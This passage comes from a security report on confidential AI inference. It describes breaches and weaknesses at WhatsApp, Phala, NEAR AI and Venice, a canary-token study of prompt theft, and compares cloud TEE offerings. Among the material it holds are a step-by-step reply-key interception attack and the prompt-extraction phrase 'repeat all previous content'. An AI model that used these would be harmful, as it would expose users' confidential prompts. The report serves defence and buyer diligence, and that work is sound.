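The report also contained no nonce or timestamp. Anyone who broke into one TEE once and copied its report and connection keys could have shown that report to every later user from a server anywhere, so a leak that should have exposed one session could have exposed all later ones. Meta now includes a random number from the client's opening message in each report. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the whole opening exchange, which also ties the report to the connection's keys.

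Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons for each. It also restricted which processors the app trusts, because SEV-SNP doesn't fully protect against physical attacks. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. Making software images fully reproducible remained difficult.

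Trail of Bits concluded that these were implementation errors, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, but that other deployments probably contain the same ones. Negative testing, in which developers give a system wrong or malicious input and confirm that the system rejects it, would have revealed many of them.

### Two million prompts with bait in them

Auditors could find WhatsApp's errors because they had access to the system's internals, whereas customers of most AI services see only the answers. The industrial security company Dragos devised a way to detect leaks from outside. Its research chief described the method in November in Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

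Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of fake credentials, such as keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud. Security researchers call such bait canary tokens. Because each token appeared in only one prompt, any attempt to use it proved that somebody had read that prompt.

The bait exposed break-ins at three inference providers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and the thief began testing some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the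 stolen requests before any model ran, so the thief was apparently copying traffic where it first arrived. Customers' requests took the same route, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thief copied those too.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, where requests go to the cheapest seller, some sellers had turned on logging and were collecting prompts. One of them, apparently an individual with a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. A routing service had forwarded one of the stolen keys to this marketplace without telling its customers. The service has since told Dragos that it has stopped.

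A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Among prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), it opened the links in about two-thirds. It also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell its models. In another case, someone posted a prompt's link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

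### What the study means for promises and for TEEs

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers through one interface, acted on the findings on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces that it removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each a provider's entry point for a particular model. Dragos had flagged some of these endpoints and OpenRouter included others as a precaution, so the number does not measure how many providers broke their promises. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and requires validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status.

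*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three by 1 December. It also reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's announcement with an explanation. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. Some of these requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). MiniMax switched off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It said it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

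A retention promise therefore has several weaknesses that a customer can't see. It doesn't stop an intruder from copying a prompt as it arrives. It binds the company that receives the request, but the request may pass through other companies, each of which can read all of it. A provider's security system may also keep part of a prompt while its chat service keeps nothing, as happened at MiniMax. Customers can tell OpenRouter to use only ZDR endpoints, which excludes providers that openly store data, but the thefts included requests sent under such a flag.

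The study doesn't show that TEEs would have done better, because it doesn't report results separately for confidential machines. It also doesn't name the breached providers. The bait keys reveal a theft only if the thief tries them. Someone who only collects prompts to train a model would go undetected, so a provider with no detected leaks may still be leaking prompts.

If customers had encrypted their prompts for an attested TEE, the thief who copied arriving traffic would have obtained only ciphertext, but the thief would have obtained readable prompts if the provider decrypted them at an ordinary front-end server. The marketplace sellers could not have logged prompts encrypted for a machine they didn't control. A TEE would have stopped the link-opening scanner only if the attested program had no way to pass links out, which a customer could confirm by having someone read its code.

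### Phala's two incidents

The removed providers were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). Phala runs models only in TEEs. TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of three removals is more than their share. However, a single case is weak evidence of how often such providers fail.

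Phala's breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller argues, plausibly, that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack, but someone still has to notice when the protection is off. Customers who use OpenRouter normally send it readable prompts and rely on it to check the server that processes them. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems, with Phala's production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month to 11 November, and has sent none since.

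Five months earlier, Phala had suffered a different breach, in the business of renting confidential VMs to customers who run their own software. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes the attack in unusual detail:

1. The attacker collected the identifiers of customers' VMs from a public listing and from places such as published attestation data.
2. For each VM, the attacker asked Phala's management interface to replace the pre-launch script, a program that runs inside the VM with full privileges just before the customer's containers start.
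3. The interface looked up the VM by its identifier and made the change without checking who owned it.
4. Saving the change restarted the VM. The new script ran and sent the VM's decrypted secrets to the attacker's server.

About 100 VMs ran the script. The first unauthorised change came at 22:26 UTC on 31 May, and Phala learned of the attack from a customer the following afternoon. It fixed the interface an hour later, stopped the affected VMs and reversed the changes. In its *Security incident notice* (2026), published the same day, Phala told affected customers to replace their machines and every secret stored in them.

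Phala's code contained two functions for finding a VM, one that checked ownership and one that didn't. An AI coding assistant had used the simpler one, which skipped the check. A legitimate request succeeds with either function, so neither the tests nor the human review caught the error. Phala has since made its tests fail if any function that changes a VM skips the ownership check. Phala kept a full log of changes, which made the repair quick, but nobody was watching the log during the attack. As of June, Phala planned to add alerts for such attempts and limits on where a VM can send data, but had not yet done so.

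Secrets left the VMs even though, as Phala points out, the attack did not affect the hardware or the chain of attestation. The VMs evidently received their keys after an outsider had changed their start-up script, so key release did not depend on the owner's approval of that script. Customers who used Phala's blockchain-based key service were not affected, because their changes go through a route that the faulty interface could not reach. Buyers should therefore ask who can change what runs inside a VM and whether the key service would refuse to give keys to the changed version.

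### NEAR AI's model server

On 8 November, an attacker was running code inside one of NEAR AI's inference servers. NEAR AI, like Phala, sells access to models in TEEs, and the browser maker Brave uses the service for some chats with its assistant, Leo. The attacker got in through SGLang, open-source software for serving models.

SGLang has a function for replacing a model's weights while the server is running. Miller explains that this function can execute code contained in the data it receives, so administrators are meant to protect it with a password. NEAR AI never set one in its configuration. The company's own proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, was supposed to block outside requests to such functions, but a bug let one through.

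NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. From the server, the attacker reached other systems, downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that had no TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. The company found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or user-uploaded files from its discontinued chat product.

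NEAR AI replied that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". That matches the limits described at the start, but in its report the company gives an SGLang vulnerability as the cause and does not mention the missing password or the bug in its own proxy. According to Miller, either setting the password or fixing the proxy bug would have blocked this attack.

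NEAR AI fixed all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that, as of 10 November, NEAR AI had not said which SGLang versions were affected, whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server, or whether those requests included any Leo chats. NEAR AI mentions exposure of requests only for 8 November, while Miller places the intrusion between 6 and 8 November.

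A breach that spreads from one inference server to account data involves a separate failure. An inference server only needs to receive prompts and return answers. If it also holds credentials for the provider's other systems, or can connect to them, a bug in the model software exposes much more than one day's prompts.

### The reply key in Venice's encryption

Venice resells access to models that run in other companies' TEEs. Its end-to-end encrypted mode is meant to keep prompts and answers secret from Venice itself. KTibow, a security researcher who traces which provider really serves a resold model, reported a way around it in November. According to Miller, the mode uses a format that NEAR AI designed, in which the client encrypts the prompt but sends the key for the answer in an unencrypted header, a line of delivery information attached to the request. A dishonest insider at Venice,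 or an intruder on its servers, could exploit this as follows:

1. The client encrypts a prompt for the TEE and attaches its own public key, which the TEE is to use for the answer.
2. Venice's server passes the request on. It rewrites the header on every request anyway, and the insider has it insert a different public key.
3. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer with the key it finds in the header.
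4. The insider decrypts and reads the answer, then encrypts it again with the client's key, so that the client notices nothing.

KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could expose the prompt by inserting an instruction such as "repeat all previous content", which would make the model copy the conversation into its answer.

KTibow reported a weakness but no theft. The TEE in this example is genuine and its attestation is correct, but the client has verified only which machine can read the prompt, not which key the machine will use for the reply. Putting the reply key inside the encrypted part of the request and having the TEE reject anything added outside that part would fix the weakness.

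### Why reviewers missed the flaws

WhatsApp's service received far more professional scrutiny than the smaller ones. Meta hired NCC Group as well as Trail of Bits, and NCC Group's findings appear in its *Public Report* (2025). NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the work and listed 21 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. It also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute in 2025.

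Volunteers do most of the checking of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted mode. Miller knows of one professional audit, zkSecurity's 2025 examination of Dstack, the container system on which all three depend. He also knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws) for this software.

The volunteers nearly found the attack on NEAR AI. A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. By its own account, its audits had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack, which relied on a bug in the proxy and a control function that could run code. Each weakness seemed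 tolerable as long as the other part of the system worked.

Reviewers usually collect the attestation evidence and look for ways the host could change the running program without changing the measurement. This works well for finding errors like those in WhatsApp's configuration files, but is less likely to reveal a bug in the approved program itself.

Four volunteer reviews of Venice's encryption code since March, including one by Miller and two by the Slovak developer Juraj Bednar, had missed the problem with the reply key. Several reviews of the same code are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, especially if all the reviewers look for the same kind of flaw. Asking one reviewer to attack the system as a dishonest reseller would might have been more useful than a fifth review.

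Open code and saved records did help with investigation afterward. NEAR AI publishes its deployment configurations, so outsiders could confirm that the password was missing and check the company's account against its files. Public logs of attestation evidence also let an investigator establish later which program ran on a given day. Customers of the unnamed providers in the Dragos study have no such record and must rely on what the companies tell them. Attackers can also read public configurations, so publishing them helps only if someone acts on what reviewers find. Teemoon had recorded the missing password about three months before the attack.

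### A checklist for deployers and buyers

These tests supplement the verification procedure described earlier. A deployer can run most of them on a test system, and a buyer without access to one can ask the provider to demonstrate the results.

| Test | Result to expect | Case |
|---|---|---|
| List every file, setting, script and hardware table that the VM loads, then alter each one | The measurement changes, or the VM rejects the input | WhatsApp |
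| Show the client an old attestation report, and one whose stated firmware version differs from the certificate's | The client refuses both | WhatsApp |
| Switch a server to developer or bypass mode | Clients and the key service refuse it, and an alert goes off | Phala, November |
| Try to change a VM from an account that doesn't own it | The interface refuses and records the attempt | Phala, June |
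| Change the start-up script from the owner's account | The key service withholds the keys until the owner approves the new version | Phala, June |
| Call every administrative function of the inference server, first from outside and then from behind the proxy | Each one demands a password or is switched off | NEAR AI |
| List the credentials inside the inference TEE and the systems it can connect to | It has only what it needs to serve requests | NEAR AI |
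| Alter each unencrypted field of a request on its way to the TEE, including the reply key | The TEE rejects the request | Venice |
| Ask which companies handle a prompt, and whether the ZDR promise covers their security logs | A written list and a written answer | Dragos study |
| Put unique fake credentials in some prompts and watch for their use | No use, which is reassuring but proves nothing | Dragos study |
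| Ask for the latest professional audit, its scope and the issues left open | An audit that covers the inference server and proxy as well as the TEE | NEAR AI, Venice |
| Save the attestation evidence from each session | A later investigation can establish what was running | NEAR AI |

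## What cloud companies guarantee to customers who rent machines

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out confidential VMs with a GPU in confidential mode. In most of these machines, the chips sign the attestation evidence, so customers can check it against certificates from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. For AI work, Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies on Nitro, an isolation system that Amazon itself designs, runs and vouches for. Nitro covers machines with many GPUs, whereas the confidential VMs that Azure and Google list have one GPU each.

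### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft lists one family of confidential GPU machines, the NCCads H100 v5. It combines a fourth-generation AMD EPYC processor, protected by SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA H100. The GPU has 94 gigabytes of memory, according to Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series*. A model with 47 billion parameters stored at two bytes each would fill that memory and leave no room for the text it is processing. Models stored in more compact formats can have more parameters. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, takes up 59 gibibytes and would fit.

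Microsoft made the machine generally available in September 2024 in two regions, East US 2 and West Europe (Hande, 2024, *General Availability*). Its documentation includes a command that lists the current locations. Customers cannot resize the machine and must arrange their own backup for outages. Microsoft warns that an approved quota is only a credit limit and does not guarantee that a machine will be available.

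The two defences against the Heracles attack are ciphertext hiding and a launch policy that stops the host from moving a guest's pages. Fourth-generation EPYC chips lack ciphertext hiding, so a customer should ask whether Azure's launch policy blocks these moves. The customer also has to trust Microsoft's paravisor.

Azure's Intel TDX machines went on general release in February 2026, according to Parkhe (2026), in *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*. They are general-purpose and memory-optimised machines, suitable for a key broker or a small model that runs without GPU. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) describes two newer features that affect the trust a customer places in Azure:

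- **Direct device links.** In November, Microsoft demonstrated a TDX machine exchanging up to 400 gigabits of network data per second with Azure Boost, Microsoft's own networking and storage hardware, without a bounce buffer. The VM verifies the device first, but the customer then has to trust a device that the operator supplies. The demonstration did not involve a GPU.
- **Local sealing.** This preview feature lets a confidential VM restore its encrypted state and restart during an outage without contacting the attestation or key services. That helps with availability, but a restart is normally an opportunity to refuse the key to a VM with a known flaw. A model owner who depends on withdrawing approval should ask whether they can turn local sealing off.

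For models that need several GPUs, Azure has so far shown only a technology preview. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) describes a demonstration that used NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal to run a 397-billion-parameter model on four GPUs in one node of a Vera Rubin NVL72.

The evidence in this design has three parts. A platform token contains measurements of the machine's firmware, a tenant token contains measurements of the customer's kernel, and a report from each GPU describes its firmware and configuration. A small local verifier checks the signatures, which lead back to an NVIDIA certificate, and confirms that the two tokens belong together. It then compares the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and checks that all four GPUs are in the protected mode.

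The hardware starts a fresh chain of measurements after the start-up firmware has run, so the customer does not have to trust that firmware. This would remove a weakness of rented VMs, which is that the operator often supplies the first code to run. Microsoft presents the work as a step towards future products, and buyers cannot plan around it until there is a release date.

### Google Cloud

Google offers two confidential GPU machines. The A3 High has an H100 and an Intel processor with TDX, and became generally available in July 2025, according to Google Cloud's release notes. The G4 has an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 and has been in preview since June 2026.

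Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists the A3 High in three zones: the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio. It also lists the G4 in 36 zones across 19 regions. A July summary, *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026), describes the G4 as available in every Google region, but the official list does not include Tokyo or São Paulo, where Google sells other confidential machines.

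The confidential H100, which is generally available, is harder to rent continuously than the G4, which is in preview. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can get the H100 only as a spot machine, which Google can take back when it needs the capacity, or through flex-start, which supplies a machine for a limited time when one becomes free. They can rent the G4 on demand or reserve it. Neither machine supports live migration, the transfer of a running VM to another host, so maintenance on the host can interrupt the service.

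The G4's processor protection is weaker because Google uses AMD's older SEV, which was not designed to withstand a malicious hypervisor. A host that broke into the VM would also get the GPU's session keys. A customer who checks only the GPU's evidence would not notice the weakness, because the GPU is in confidential mode. Google's documentation describes attestation as part of its SEV-SNP and TDX images, but not of its SEV images. A buyer should therefore ask who signs the processor's evidence on a G4.

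Google offers SEV-SNP only on machines without GPUs, and all its SEV-SNP machines use AMD's Milan chips. A dishonest operator can forge attestation reports from these chips, so a Google Cloud customer who distrusts the operator should choose TDX.

A guest running under TDX on the A3 High is exposed to DDRop, because the machine uses a fourth-generation Xeon and Intel's list of chips with cryptographic integrity starts with the fifth generation. Google's C4 machines have newer Xeon 6 processors, but their TDX support is still in preview and they have no GPUs.

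Confidential Space, Google's service for running containers in confidential VMs, lets customers use Intel Trust Authority, a verifier that Google does not run. The service now supports Hopper GPUs.

A customer's checks can fail because of a change Google made. In October 2025, a firmware update changed the format of SEV-SNP attestation reports, and Google warned that software written for the old format might break. Earlier that year, remote attestation stopped working for confidential VMs that ran Ubuntu 25.04 or one version of SUSE Linux. Google dated the problem to 20 June and published the notice on 14 July. A service that releases keys only after a successful check could not have started new machines with those systems, so deployers should keep an older tested image available.

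Wang and colleagues tested the A3 High and suggest planning for 15 to 25 percent more capacity than an unprotected service would need. They used an Ubuntu 24.04 image, but Google now officially supports only Ubuntu 22.04 and one version of its own container system on that machine. Google also doesn't support joining confidential GPU machines into clusters, so customers can't split a model across several VMs to get around the one-GPU limit.

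### Google's confidential TPU

According to Google's documentation, customers cannot attach TPUs to confidential VMs. In November 2026 the company announced a separate system, the TPU 8tx, for confidential inference. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google aims the system at governments and regulated companies that want to run advanced models on sensitive data.

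The 8tx uses fifth-generation AMD EPYC processors. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says that prompts and weights stay encrypted in the processor's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU is working. Google has not yet published key security details.

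Google also plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centres. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, argued that the 8tx reduces the risk that a site's operators will reach sensitive data, even in someone else's building. This claim is hard to accept without more detail, because TEE.fail worked on the same generation of AMD processor and a site's staff could fit the interposer it needs. Model owners should ask Google how the 8tx resists such attacks before sending weights to a building they don't control.

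### How AWS Nitro works

Amazon's Nitro system moves the work of running virtual machines onto dedicated hardware and a small hypervisor, and provides no administrative login. AWSInsider (2024) quotes Amazon as saying that "there is no mechanism for any Amazon employee to access" a customer's Nitro machine or the data it sends to an accelerator. The guarantee covers Amazon's P4, P5, G5 and G6 GPU machines and its machines with Trainium and Inferentia chips. A P5 machine can have eight H100s, so Nitro's guarantee covers much larger models than Azure's or Google's confidential VMs can run.

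In a confidential VM, the processor protects the guest from the hypervisor. Under Nitro, Amazon's hypervisor provides the protection, so the customer has to trust it. Nitro is a strong defence against a rogue administrator, who has no tool for reading a customer's memory. It is a weaker defence if Amazon installs a different hypervisor, whether by choice or on a government's orders.

Outsiders cannot easily check a claim about who can access a system. In June 2025, before AWS released instance attestation, Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledged this but added that a third party had verified Nitro's restrictions on operators. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon has since announced a new generation, Nitro V7. A buyer should ask for a review that covers the generation they will rent, and check whether the reviewers examined the running code or only the design.

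### What AWS attestation proves

AWS has two products that let a customer prove which software is running. Nitro Enclaves are small isolated machines with no outside network connection. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of an AWS talk, describes them as a way to keep out the customer's own administrators. The same talk presented EC2 instance attestation as bringing similar features to machines with GPUs and other AI accelerators. (EC2 is Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, which it calls instances.)

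Before this, a customer could configure an instance so that its own administrators had no access, but could not verify that a running instance had that configuration, according to AWS (2025). The new procedure has four steps:

1. The customer builds a machine image with a fixed set of software. A tool calculates its reference measurements, as AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains.
2. The customer starts an instance from the image. NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual TPM, records what the instance loads.
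3. A program in the instance requests an attestation document, which the Nitro Hypervisor signs.
4. Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) compares the measurements with the customer's policy before it allows the use of a key. A customer can have their own key service check the document instead.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes attestation as proof to any party that only trusted software, drivers and boot processes are running. The proof doesn't cover the earliest boot code, which Amazon controls. Two registers in the attestation document would generally measure this code, but AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that they always contain constant values so that Amazon can update the code safely. Their values would stay the same if Amazon changed the code, whether to fix a bug or to spy on a customer.

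The root of trust is also inside Nitro, according to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*. A customer who uses an independent key service can choose who evaluates the attestation document, but still has to trust that AWS wrote it honestly. The document describes the instance's software. A customer who wants evidence signed by the GPU has to ask AWS whether the machine can supply it.

The arrangement works well when the party to be guarded against is not Amazon. For example, an AI company might install its model in a bank's AWS account. The bank's administrators control the account, but the AI company's key service gives the decryption key only to an instance running the approved image. Both sides trust Amazon to report truthfully what is running. The AI company must keep the key outside the bank's account so that the bank's administrators cannot change the rules for releasing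 it.

### What the contract adds

Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that Amazon includes the restriction on operator access in its Service Terms. A customer could therefore claim a breach of contract if Amazon's staff read their data. But the customer would first have to discover the breach, which attestation would not reveal. Cloud contracts also usually cap damages, and the cap may be far below the value of a model's weights. The customer's lawyer should check that cap and any exception for legal orders.

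Product documentation mostly describes how a service works, so customers should not assume that it entitles them to compensation if the service fails. This applies to Microsoft's statement that its GPU machine enables the "secure offload of data, models and computation", Google's lists of zones and features, and AWS's description of what attestation proves. On Azure and Google Cloud, attestation partly makes up for this uncertainty because customers can use it to detect some failures before sending any data.

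A buyer with enough bargaining power should try to get the most important terms into the contract, including the exact processor generation and protection mode, a deadline for installing security updates, and advance notice of firmware changes that affect attestation. Buyers should check the terms for preview products separately, since providers often exclude them from normal service commitments.

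### The offers compared

"Ask" in the table marks a point on which a buyer should get a written answer.

| Question | Azure NCCads H100 v5 | Google A3 High | Google G4 | AWS GPU and Trainium machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | General release | General release | Preview | General release, including instance attestation |
| Processor protection | SEV-SNP | TDX | SEV | Nitro |
| GPUs in confidential mode | 1 H100 | 1 H100 | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | Ask; Nitro's guarantee does not depend on it |
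| Locations | 2 regions at launch | 3 zones | 36 zones | Instance attestation in all commercial regions |
| Who signs the evidence? | AMD and NVIDIA chips | Intel and NVIDIA chips | NVIDIA chip for the GPU; ask about the processor | Amazon's hypervisor |
| Who can verify it? | The customer or a service | The customer, Google or Intel | Ask | The customer or Amazon |
| Who supplies the VM's first code? | Microsoft, at least the paravisor | Ask | Ask | Amazon |
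| Can the customer rebuild and compare that code? | Ask | Ask | Ask | No, the measurements are constant |
| Does the guarantee exclude physical attacks? | AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus | Intel excludes them | AMD excludes them | Ask |

### Differences that could decide a purchase

A customer who wants protection from the cloud company itself should choose a machine whose evidence comes from the chipmakers. Azure's H100 machine and Google's A3 High both qualify, but neither protects against someone at the data centre with an interposer. A customer whose main concern is hackers, rogue administrators or its own staff can reasonably use Nitro.

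Model size may rule out the first choice. A hospital can run GPT-OSS-120B on one confidential H100, but a 397-billion-parameter model needs about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, more than four times the memory of Azure's GPU. The model's owner can use Nitro, wait for Azure's bare-metal product, or look for a smaller cloud company that offers several protected GPUs in one VM. Yin and Wang's tests on a B300 server show that the hardware supports this.

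Buyers should ask smaller companies the same questions as large ones, plus some about the systems around the TEE. They should ask a small provider to demonstrate that its management interface would reject the kind of change that led to Phala's first breach, and to say which data centre houses the machines.

The choice of machine also depends on the length of the rental. Google's confidential H100 suits work that can stop and restart, such as processing a batch of medical records overnight. A chat service that has to be available all day would need Azure's machine, or the G4 if the customer accepts its weaker protection and preview status. Anyone choosing the G4 for its availability would benefit from first asking Google when the G4 will support SEV-SNP.

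## What AI services guarantee to customers who send prompts

Most organisations that use AI send prompts to a finished service rather than renting their own machines. The service's provider chooses the hardware, writes the software and decides what to store. Providers make four different promises about those prompts and tend to advertise all of them as "private".

Suppose a law firm asks a model to review a draft merger agreement. The provider may promise not to keep the draft (zero data retention, or ZDR), or to store it only in encrypted form under a key the firm controls. The firm can then make the stored copy unreadable by withdrawing the key. Under either promise, the provider still needs a readable copy of the draft while the model runs.

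If a provider promises that its staff cannot see the draft, it enforces this with access controls on people, but its own programs can still read everything. To let the customer verify that nobody sees the draft, the provider needs an attested TEE, code that outsiders can examine, and client software that checks the attestation.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recommends asking where a provider stores data, how long it keeps them and what it does with them. A provider could answer all three falsely and the customer would have no way of knowing, so the table also lists who can check the answers.

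| Service | Stage | Promise | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Released | Verifiable | The user's device, and researchers |
| Google Private AI Compute | Released | Staff cannot see data; partly verifiable | The user's device, and hired auditors |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Released | Verifiable | The app, and researchers |
| OpenAI ZDR | Released to eligible API customers | Not kept | Nobody outside OpenAI |
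| OpenAI Private Safety Processing | In testing in August 2026, with rollout planned from September | Customer's storage or keys; staff cannot see data | The customer, for its own storage |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Limited testing | Verifiable | Ask OpenAI |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Research | Verifiable | No product yet |
| Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Release in phases | Customer's storage and keys; human review can be switched off | The customer, for its own storage |
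| Cohere Model Vault | On sale | Separation from other customers | Ask Cohere |
| Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Phala | Released | Verifiable | Customers whose software performs the check |

### Apple, Google and WhatsApp

The three consumer services handle requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. In each, a server first proves which software it runs, and the phone then encrypts the request for that server. The services also try to avoid learning who sent a request, because a company that could pick out one person's requests could send only those to a tampered server.

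To prevent this, the phone sends its encrypted request through another company's relay. The relay receives the user's network address but cannot decrypt the request, while the service that processes the request receives only the relay's address. A single-use anonymous credential proves that the sender is a legitimate user without identifying them.

The separation fails if the two companies cooperate. Fastly and Cloudflare run Apple's relays, and *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and route that person's requests to a compromised server. Even without collusion, the phone encrypts its request with a public key from the service, so a dishonest service could give each user a different key and recognise them by it. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's implementation was open to this attack, although the relay standard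 requires a defence. Apple publishes its keys in a public log, where a special key for one person would be visible.

Apple runs its service on servers built around its own chips. The design it published in 2024 has no rented VMs and no separate host to guard against. Each server runs a reduced version of Apple's operating system, without remote login or general-purpose logging, and discards its storage keys at every restart. A device sends a request only to servers whose software measurements appear in the public log. Apple publishes the software image of each production release and gives researchers a tool for running it on a Mac. It has released source code for only some security-critical parts, so researchers must study the rest as compiled programs.

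Google uses TPUs with AMD processors that run as TEEs. Relays run by other companies hide users' addresses, and anonymous tokens replace their account details. NCC Group reviewed the service in 2025 and found that timing in the relay system could identify a user under certain conditions, though it rated the risk as low. It also concluded that the design protects users' data unless Google as an organisation decides to expose it. This is strong protection against a rogue employee, but weaker than a guarantee that outsiders can verify.

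The WhatsApp app sends requests to the AMD and NVIDIA machines described earlier only if the measurement of their software appears in a log that another company keeps. Meta promised to give researchers the matching software images. Outsiders cannot yet fully rebuild those images from source, so they too have to analyse compiled programs.

With all three services, the company that runs the service also supplies the software that performs the check on the user's phone. An update to WhatsApp or to the phone's operating system could remove the check. Researchers therefore have to examine the client as well as the server. Business customers can avoid this dependence if the provider gives them the raw evidence and they verify it with their own software.

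### OpenAI

Zero Data Retention (ZDR), one of three OpenAI offerings with similar names, is available to eligible API customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that it does not cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep a ZDR customer's prompts and answers after processing the request, and its staff cannot review them. The one exception is images that automated checks flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

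Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on 19 August, looks for signs of misuse across many requests. It needs a record of past requests, which stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI would store the record, encrypted with the customer's keys, and its staff would have no copy of those keys.

The keys protect the stored record, but not the prompt while the model or the monitoring program is processing it. OpenAI's announcement does not mention attestation, so, judging by the announcement, customers rely on OpenAI's word about what the monitoring program does. OpenAI has since published the technical white paper it promised for September, which buyers can search for evidence that customers can check independently.

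Private Inference is the OpenAI service that uses confidential computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers had begun testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted until they are inside what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments, and that OpenAI is adding hardware for a wider release but has not set a date. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the product page lists the service as an alpha, with no price yet.

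An alpha can change before release, and the word "attested" leaves several questions open. Before relying on Private Inference, a customer should ask:

- which processors and GPUs sign the evidence, and whether customers receive it in raw form;
- whether OpenAI publishes the code, or lets an auditor read it and certify the measurement;
- where the customer's encrypted connection ends;
- whether the software for Private Safety Processing runs inside the same attested environment;
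- what happens to an image that the checks flag as possible abuse material, given that OpenAI's staff now review such images by hand.

### Anthropic and Cohere

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference. It is also releasing a separate product that gives customers control of stored data, and people can easily confuse the two.

The design comes from the 2025 white paper with Pattern Labs, which describes how someone could build a confidential service and makes no claim about how Claude runs. Besides the attestation check described earlier, the paper gives another way to keep a prompt readable only to the TEE. The customer's software encrypts the prompt through a key service that lets only an approved TEE decrypt it. The software then doesn't have to check any evidence, but whoever controls the key service's rules can read the prompts.

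Pattern Labs and Anthropic also treat data other than the prompt as confidential. A modern service caches the results of earlier prompts to save time, retrieves documents, and connects to outside tools. A law firm's draft may be safe inside the TEE while the model sends a search query containing the client's name to an ordinary web service. A buyer should ask which of these features work in confidential mode and where the data they use goes.

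The product, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), followed in September 2026. Anthropic had begun keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, to look for misuse. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three controls that customers can switch on separately:

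- **Customer-owned storage.** The record of past activity goes into the customer's own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
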